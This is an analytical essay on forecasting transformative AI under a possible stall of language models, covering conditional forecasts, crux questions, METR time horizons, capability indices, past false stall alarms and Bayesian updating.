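Suppose a forecaster gives a 52.5% chance of arrival by 2032, as in the worked example. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 she will be convinced language models will never get there, and she would then lower her forecast to 11%. Otherwise, she says, she would stay at 52.5% because nothing will have changed. Those forecasts average 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 52.5% = 44.2%, which doesn't match her current 52.5%. She has forgotten that two years without a stall would also be evidence. She can raise her forecast for that case to 63%, lower today's to 44%, or change one of the other two numbers. The check doesn't show which number is wrong, and badly chosen numbers can still pass it.

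She should answer all three questions separately. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for *q* and *p*₁ and calculated *p*₀ from them, which saved time but made almost any answer look consistent. The check applies to one person's answers and may not hold for a group's medians, because each median can come from a different person. For one version of the question about dangerous abilities, the worried group's median risk was 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no, although its overall median never fell below 20% during the study.

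A rough version of the check helped one sceptic, who had first put the risk at one in a hundred million. The sceptic saw about a 50% chance of revising this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it was probably already too low. The sceptic raised it tenfold, which moved it in the right direction, and later raised it tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

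### How much a condition matters

A crux is a question whose answer would move a forecaster's probability on a larger question. Rosenberg and colleagues measured cruxes by their value of information, which takes into account both how far an answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is. An equivalent formula starts from a measure of uncertainty,

*H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

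which is one bit when *x* is 50% and zero when *x* is 0% or 100%. The value of information is the average fall in uncertainty:

*H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

Dividing this by *H*(*p*) compares the crux with an oracle that reveals the final outcome. The table applies this measure to the worked example, again assuming a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, the forecaster will be convinced that language models will never reach arrival.

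| Forecast | Today | If convinced | If not | Share of an oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2032 | 52.5% | 11% | 63% | 14% |
| Near-term risk | 10.5% | 2.3% | 12.6% | 4% |
| Century risk | 18% | 15% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

A stall should therefore change her dates a lot but her estimate of the century's risk only slightly. If she feels that a stall would greatly change the century estimate too, she either doubts that another approach would replace the stalled one or thinks the replacement would be much safer. She should work out which before a stall occurs.

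### What moved worried people and sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants argued online and in video calls, and worked with the researchers to produce about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best of these into precise questions, nearly all resolving by 2030.

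The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this movement had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried people who lowered their forecasts credited the public and political reaction to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap between their forecasts.

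For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Its median risk estimate was 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't. The same news wouldn't have changed the sceptics' estimate, but they would have moved to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Such questions are little help to someone preparing for a stall, because they don't specify what evidence would persuade the trusted people.

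The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities. A typical pair of opponents expected the answer to reduce their 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. Most of the narrowing would come from worried people relaxing if evaluators found nothing. Adding up the effects of several such cruxes would be wrong, because the events are related. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists how to combine them as an open problem, since nobody asked participants how they would react to combinations of events.

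The condition closest to a stall was a fall in yearly corporate investment in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level or less. The worried group thought this 12% likely, and its median risk was 10% if investment fell that far and about 26% if it didn't. That is a much bigger drop than in the worked example, where century risk fell from 18% to 15%. This may be because investment pays for every approach, so a collapse would also delay the successors to language models, whereas a stall in language models might send money towards those successors. Participants may also have failed to separate the argument from its dates. They spent about ten minutes on each such question, so their numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

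### Disagreement about dates and about danger

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its chance of arrival gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Almost all of their disagreement about this milestone was therefore about how dangerous it would be rather than whether AI would reach it.

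The two groups disagreed widely about when AI would reach a higher milestone, displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. But they gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm within a thousand years. If arrival means AI that powerful, much of their disagreement was about dates. Two people have to agree on what counts as arrival before they can tell whether a stall should narrow their disagreement.

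In August 2025 METR published a smaller study, a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, which found a similar split between 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Assuming that AI first outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so that condition removed most of the disagreement. They would have learned little from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

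The experts and superforecasters continued to disagree about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving of world energy use in one year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. METR calls the results only suggestive, since the sample was tiny and some participants seemed to understand the threefold speed-up differently. The forecasts also predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026. Even so, evidence about the pace of AI brought the two groups closer together on pace but not on harm, as one would expect if the two judgements rest on different premises.

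### Finding better questions

The obvious questions are often poor cruxes. In the adversarial collaboration, the median person on each side would not have changed their risk estimate after learning whether the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government required testing before AI systems were released.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the interview answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative each was. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

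That is a low standard, because people choose popular questions that interest them, not ones that indicate something else. The result also rests on eight people's quick forecasts about a remote outcome. But the 10% rule is a good one for anyone writing questions about a stall. The top-rated question, about AI causing many deaths and the authorities responding badly, had 6.3% of an oracle's value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

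Language models can suggest cruxes with much less effort. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked each model to name an event in the next thirty days that would help answer each one. They measured how far the market price moved when the event was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment chosen with hindsight. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones would probably do better. Market prices also move for unrelated reasons, which makes any single score unreliable.

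The benchmark is most useful for showing how much the wording of a conditional question matters. One question asked whether anyone would return any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's question required both an arrest and a charge. When police arrested two suspects, the market moved by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. A forecaster who waits for an official declaration that language models have stalled could also be waiting for an event that adds little to what is already known.

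Asking a model what its cruxes are may not reveal them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models repeatedly forecast 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. It compared the cruxes a model named in advance with the factual points on which the separate forecasts disagreed. After cruxes with the same meaning were grouped, 13.4% of the groups for the basketball games contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. In one game, a model predicted that free throws would be the crux, but its forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match.

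The study used mainly small models and counted trivial disagreements equally with important ones, so the missed cruxes may not have mattered much. It also provides no direct evidence about people. But forecasters can easily borrow its method. Several people can each write a full forecast of what would follow a stall, then look for the facts on which they differ. A forecaster working alone can put her own probabilities on somebody else's list of conditions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that correcting a flawed model is much easier than making one.

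### Conditional questions that go wrong

If a condition never occurs, nobody can score the forecast that depended on it. A forecaster who gives a stall a 5% chance expects, with 95% probability, never to learn how good her forecast for that case was, so she has little reason to make it carefully. Forecasts about distant outcomes have the same problem. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to answer four pairs of conditional questions about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, in a series that closes in 2100. It is better to add nearer outcomes that somebody can check, and to score the forecast for whichever case occurs.

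People also mistake conditionals for claims about causes. Suppose a forecaster says the risk would be higher if the government passed strict AI laws. She may think the laws would reduce the risk, but that a government would pass them only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that participants could read their questions as being about the effect of an event or about everything its occurrence would reveal. They think most participants read them the second way.

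If language models stall, the forecast can depend heavily on the cause. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that they stop improving by 2028, made up of a 12% chance that they reach a technical limit and an 8% chance that governments or companies hold them back. She gives arrival by 2032 an 11% chance after a technical limit and a 40% chance after a deliberate slowdown. Her forecast if progress stops for either reason is then (0.12 × 11% + 0.08 × 40%)/0.2, or about 23%. If she wrote down only the 23% and language models then reached a technical limit, her prepared answer would be about twice the 11% she gives for that case.

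Some questions leave out a scenario that respondents may expect. The expert panel LEAP asked its members whether a slow, moderate or rapid scenario would best match AI in 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. A critic complained that people who expected less had no option to choose. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" made the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. That is a fair defence of the question as a general survey, but the slow category combines people who expect slightly slower progress with people who expect a stall, so the answers can't be used to estimate the chance of a stall.

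The same question had another fault. It asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" would give the same answer as someone who thought that share only slightly more likely than not. The institute corrected its description after the criticism.

Even the format of the answer can affect a forecast. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered with odds after seeing some examples. A forecaster should give all three of her numbers in the same format, or the differences between them may come from the format.

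### Why one group forecasts at full speed

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that it would start forecasting dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided that a forecast that assumed full speed was more informative than one that tried to account for the chances of various slowdowns.

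The change makes their dates easier to compare, since two people who agree about the technology no longer publish different dates because they disagree about politics. But a conditional date is not a prediction of when the AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives arrival by 2032 a 60% chance at full speed and 30% after a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. Her unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%, the same as in the worked example. A reader who took the 60% as her prediction would think she expects the AI sooner than she does.

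The condition could also excuse almost any missed date, since someone can always point to a project that could have gone faster. Forecasters who use it should say in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

### Three questions about a stall

The questions below use METR's time horizon at 80% success, though another measure of progress could replace it. Each should have a written answer before 2028.

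1. *Will the longest time horizon of any language model released by the end of 2028 be less than twice the longest of any released by the end of 2027?* Use the central estimates that METR has published by 31 March 2029. The answer is no if METR reports that the best model is beyond what its tasks can measure. The question is void if METR publishes no estimate for a model released in 2028, or if laws or agreements among developers restricted the training of leading models for more than six months of that year. At a doubling every four months, the record would grow eightfold in a year, so failing to double would be a severe shortfall.

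2. *Will an AI system have founded a company and grown it to $1 billion of yearly revenue, with no human help, by the end of 2032?* Give one probability supposing that the answer to the first question is yes, another supposing that it is no, and a third supposing only that the first question is not void. The third should be the weighted average of the other two. The answer is yes if audited accounts show the revenue and an independent auditor confirms that people supplied only the starting money and any signatures the law requires. Companies take time to grow, so these probabilities should be lower than for AI that merely could do this.

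3. *If the answer to the first question is yes, what kind of system will be the first to reach four times the 2028 record, by the end of 2030?* Use METR's estimates published by 31 March 2031 and the developer's technical report. Give a probability to each of four answers: a system whose training began with predicting text, a system whose training began some other way, a system whose developer doesn't reveal enough to tell, and no such system. The first answer would mean that language models had only paused. The second would support Scott Alexander's expectation that companies facing a stall would quickly get another approach to work.

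## Deciding whether the current approach has stalled

Many people said in late 2024 that language models had stalled, and many said so again in August 2025. Both times, the models then improved a great deal. The mistake is easy to repeat, partly because people use "stall" for four different events.

### Four kinds of stall

| What happens | How it shows in data | Bearing on arrival |
|---|---|---|
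| One input stops paying | Each tenfold increase in that input brings a smaller gain than the last | Weak, because companies can turn to another input |
| A general capability index flattens | The best models gain fewer points per year, whoever makes them | Strong, if the index covers the abilities that arrival needs |
| One ability stays missing | Scores on tasks that need it stay low while other scores rise | Decisive, if arrival needs that ability |
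| Investment stops | Funding, revenue and spending on data centres fall | Delays every route, but is poor evidence of a technical limit |

A forecaster who cares about arrival should mainly watch for whether an ability it requires is still missing. A flattening general index matters because a model that has stopped improving at almost everything has probably stopped improving at the abilities required for arrival. But the index could keep rising while one of those abilities never appears, as Byrnes and Sutskever expect.

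Judgement was a candidate for such an ability in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added tasks that call for judgement to its usual coding tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of their other abilities kept improving exponentially. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but is hard to apply to something like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. This was only one round of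 tests, however, and later rounds would need to show the same gap before it could be called a stall.

Investment showed no sign of stopping. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

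### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

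*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at many two-hour tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

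The biggest problem in detecting a stall is that METR can run out of tasks hard enough to test new models. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. At four months per doubling, that is more than a year of progress, so a year-long stall could have gone unnoticed. Progress could also be mistaken for a stall, because a model that has completed nearly every task can't score much higher however much it improves. The November update added much longer tasks for this reason.

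The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually score. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a computer, and that models do worse on messier tasks. The people who set the reference times also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new contractor does in a day than to what an experienced employee does.

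### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both.

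Suppose *α* is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Raising its capability by ten points brings the score to 73%, another ten to 88%, and another ten to 95%. Because equal improvements in capability add less and less to the score, a single benchmark often seems to show a slowdown as models approach full marks. The index corrects for this as long as it includes harder benchmarks that models still fail.

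A score based on benchmarks can't measure an ability that no benchmark tests. A company that trains its models to do well on benchmarks will raise their scores more than their usefulness. A point on the scale also has no natural meaning, so gaining points twice as fast need not mean making twice as much progress towards running a company.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these measures with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam converted models' index scores into estimated METR horizons at 80% success. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's.

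If both measures grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or twenty months at four months per doubling. Slower improvement on real work would be a bigger problem for the forecasts, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, though that is only a few months of data. Some employee requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower the 80% horizon even for an excellent model. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to rely only on computer-scored tests.

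### Pretraining in late 2024

GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved on earlier models mainly because OpenAI did more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some time after GPT-4's release in March 2023, companies found that enlarging models and their training data brought smaller gains. By late 2024, people were saying that pretraining had stalled. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* describes how the companies then turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model.

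The observation that pretraining was delivering weaker returns than before seems to have been right. Greenblatt, who expected language models to keep advancing, also thought so in 2025. But it was a mistake to infer that the models would stop improving. OpenAI had already announced its first reasoning model, o1, and in December 2024 it announced a second generation that raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points.

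METR's measure did not support the alarm. Understanding AI reports time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, a tenfold increase in 21 months. A forecaster who tracked what models could do, rather than what one kind of training contributed, would have had no reason to think progress had stalled.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

The second alarm was about a product, GPT-5. Newport judged it only marginally better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and quoted Gary Marcus, who called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport concluded that post-training could produce incrementally better products but not the large leaps AI companies promised, and wondered whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times ran headlines suggesting the same possibility.

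Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* explains that GPT-5 seemed so unimpressive because people compared it with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with technology that was already old. The New Scientist journalist relied on two benchmarks. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, which left GPT-5 little room to improve. On a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

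METR's estimates allow a fairer comparison, and they show slightly faster progress on the 50% horizon after GPT-4 than before it. The horizon rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 to 5 minutes for GPT-4 over 34 months, doubling every 6.7 months. It then rose to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 over 29 months, doubling every 6.1 months. Obsolete took the fall from 33-fold growth in the first period to 27-fold in the second as a sign of a relative slowdown, but the second period was five months shorter.

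Greenblatt's reaction in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was much more careful than the headlines. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 to 15%, from 25% at the start of 2025. For the start of 2033, he lowered it from 50% to 45%. He had thought that 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, but it didn't. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and the 210 days over the longer term, but he suspected that this was a single jump followed by a return to the usual pace. He expected it to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

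He also worked out what would have to happen for his earlier dates to be right. Models would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks they can complete to double every 96 days. He thought this was only about 25% likely. Even then, he expected a substantial wait before AI could do all of the engineering work, and a further wait before it could do all of the research.

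One of Greenblatt's readers asked whether he was making too much of a single model, since OpenAI may have wanted a cheap product that matched its competitors, not the strongest model it could build. The question applies to any disappointing release, because a release depends on a company's commercial decisions as well as its technology. Greenblatt had used a year of measurements besides GPT-5, so his revision was less exposed to this problem than most. Other forecasters also changed their dates. Wiblin (2026) recalls that people's expected dates became much earlier after the first reasoning models, but by late 2025 were later than before those models existed.

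Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected. Understanding AI reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released six months later. That is two doublings of about 91 days each, a little faster than the pace he had considered unlikely. His 170-day trend would have put the horizon at about 6.3 hours, which is inside the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so that one measurement didn't prove him wrong. Cotra, a researcher at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR estimated in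 November.

### Whether reinforcement learning is running out

In October 2025, after GPT-5's release, the philosopher Toby Ord made a more technical case that progress would slow. He argued that reinforcement learning, which had replaced pretraining as the main source of improvement, also scales poorly.

Ord started with OpenAI's published charts for o1, which plot the model's score on a mathematics test against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and against the computing power used while answering, known as inference. Increasing inference a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line was half as steep, so by this method it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to go from 20% to 80%. He found a similar pattern in the later models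 o3 and GPT-5.

He then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Other researchers had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a comparable jump would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

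Companies had made progress anyway because they began with so little reinforcement learning that increasing it barely raised the total computing power used in training. If pretraining uses 1 unit and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1. But xAI's Grok 4 appeared to have used about as much computing power for one as for the other. At that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord expected perhaps one more jump that would add little to the total, after which companies may have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. He thought this lengthened timelines.

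Progress has not slowed as he expected. His estimate of how much computing power reinforcement learning needs could still be right, because companies rarely publish the curves needed to test it. But the estimate covers only one input, under the training methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods can get more from the same computing power. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that something like this happened, since it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration. Like the alarm about pretraining, his argument used a plausible claim about one input to make a poor forecast of overall progress.

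The cost of running models deserves more attention than it gets. If models improve mainly by thinking for longer, each answer costs more, and a chart of capabilities doesn't show that increase. A forecaster should record both whether a model can complete a long task and how much it costs to do so.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence against a stall in late 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its design and results. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free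 use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. This covers only well-specified tasks. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
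| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Every figure in the table is above 1, so the analyses disagree about how much progress sped up, but none shows it slowing down. Including unreleased models also matters because, as Mowshowitz points out, public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

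METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The more of the acceleration comes from buying computing power, the more a fall in investment would slow progress.

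The acceleration might also fade simply because the easy ideas run out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that faster research uses them up sooner, so AI must help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. She estimates that researchers already needed to work about ten times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If progress fell back to its 2024 pace, it would look like a collapse compared with 2026, but the models would still be improving quickly. A stall criterion should therefore not use 2026's record pace as its baseline.

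Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The public measurement is fairly strong evidence that benchmark progress had not slowed, but the 80% figure is much weaker evidence because readers mostly have to trust METR.

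### A written criterion

The criterion below combines the two kinds of stall that most directly affect the arrival date. Its thresholds are judgements, and a forecaster can change them, but only before the results come in.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | (a) The longest METR time horizon of any language model at 80% success. (b) The share of open-ended research tasks on which experts, without knowing who did the work, find the best model's result useful. |
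| Threshold | Either (a) less than doubles, or (b) rises by less than ten percentage points and is still under half the share that human professionals achieve. |
| Duration | 24 months, at the earliest from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. |
| Coverage | Tests at both ends include the best available models from at least three developers. |
| Void if | The tasks become too easy to measure progress, laws or agreements restrict training for more than six months, developers stop giving testers their best models, or yearly investment in AI falls by more than half. |

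If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in 24 months. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold. Growth of less than twofold would therefore be far slower than in any period since 2019, and ordinary noise is unlikely to produce such a low result if the tasks are long enough.

Measure (b) can detect a missing ability even while the horizon keeps rising. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful suggests that the measure would start near zero. Judges may become stricter as they get used to better work, so the testers should have the same people grade a mix of old results, new results and human work. The forecaster should also record which measure met its threshold, because if only (b) does, language models may keep transforming software without reaching arrival.

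The question about 2028 in the previous section covers only one year of the horizon. A "yes" would be a reason to look more closely, but she should wait for the second year before concluding that the approach has stalled.

Neither false alarm would have met measure (a). The best horizon grew at least tenfold in the 21 months before the end of 2024, then more than threefold again by the time GPT-5 came out.

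### A disappointing release and a flat trend

The rate of past false alarms gives an estimate of how much a disappointment should count. There were two in the 45 months from GPT-4's release to December 2026, or 0.53 a year, although the models were improving throughout. If such alarms occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two years is 1 − e^(−1.07), or about 66%. Suppose the chance is 90% if language models are never going to reach arrival. A disappointment is then 90/66, or about 1.4, times as likely in that case, and this is the likelihood ratio. Two alarms are too few to fix the rate precisely, but even at half the rate the chance would be 41% and the ratio 2.2, which is still modest.

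Greenblatt's 2025 revision was similar in size. He lowered his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.9 against it, and by 2033 from 50% to 45%, a ratio of 1.2. He had a year of measurements, so someone with only a bad launch and a week of headlines should usually revise their forecast by less.

A flat two-year trend is much stronger evidence because nothing like it has happened while language models were advancing. But METR's estimates since 2019 cover only three separate two-year periods. With no stall in any of them, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 1-in-5 chance of one in the next. The forecaster has reason to go lower because she also knows how far the horizon would have to fall below its trend. Suppose she gives a flat two-year trend a 4% chance if language models are going to reach arrival, and only 44% if they aren't,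 since they might keep improving until after 2028 before getting stuck.

| Observation in 2027 and 2028 | If language models never reach arrival | If they do | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one widely reported disappointment | 90% | 66% | 1.4 |
| The stall criterion is met | 44% | 4% | 11 |

These figures are consistent with the worked example, in which language models have a 0.6 chance of reaching arrival first. The overall chance of meeting the criterion is 0.4 × 44% + 0.6 × 4% = 20%, which matches her earlier estimate of the chance that she would be convinced by the end of 2028. The 4% is the least certain figure. Raising it to 10% lowers the ratio from 11 to 4.4, and using Laplace's 20% lowers it to 2.2.

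If both things happen, she shouldn't multiply 1.4 by 11, because two years without progress would produce disappointing releases anyway. Once she has counted the flat trend, the bad headlines add almost no evidence.

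## Recalculating the dates and the risk after a stall

By the time a forecaster concludes that language models have stalled, time has passed without the AI she forecast arriving, and she has seen the models stop gaining abilities that such an AI would need. These two observations affect her forecast differently, so she should work out each effect separately.

### Empty drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, used a puzzle about a lost letter to study the effect of waiting. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. Somebody opens the first four drawers and finds nothing. How likely is the letter to be in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the fifth drawer?

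The easiest method is to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two of them elsewhere. Four empty drawers leave six places, and four of those are drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk has therefore fallen from 0.8 to 4/6, or 0.67, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 1/6, or 0.17. In general, if the letter is in the desk with probability *L* and the searcher has opened *i* of the *n* drawers, the two chances are

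in the desk: (*n* − *i*)*L*/(*n* − *iL*)

in the next drawer: *L*/(*n* − *iL*)

| Empty drawers so far | Chance it is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Falk and colleagues gave each of 61 students two versions of the problem, one about the desk and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 students saw that one chance falls while the other rises, and nobody calculated the numbers correctly. In two thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the starting figures fixed, either the total chance for the desk or the chance for each drawer.

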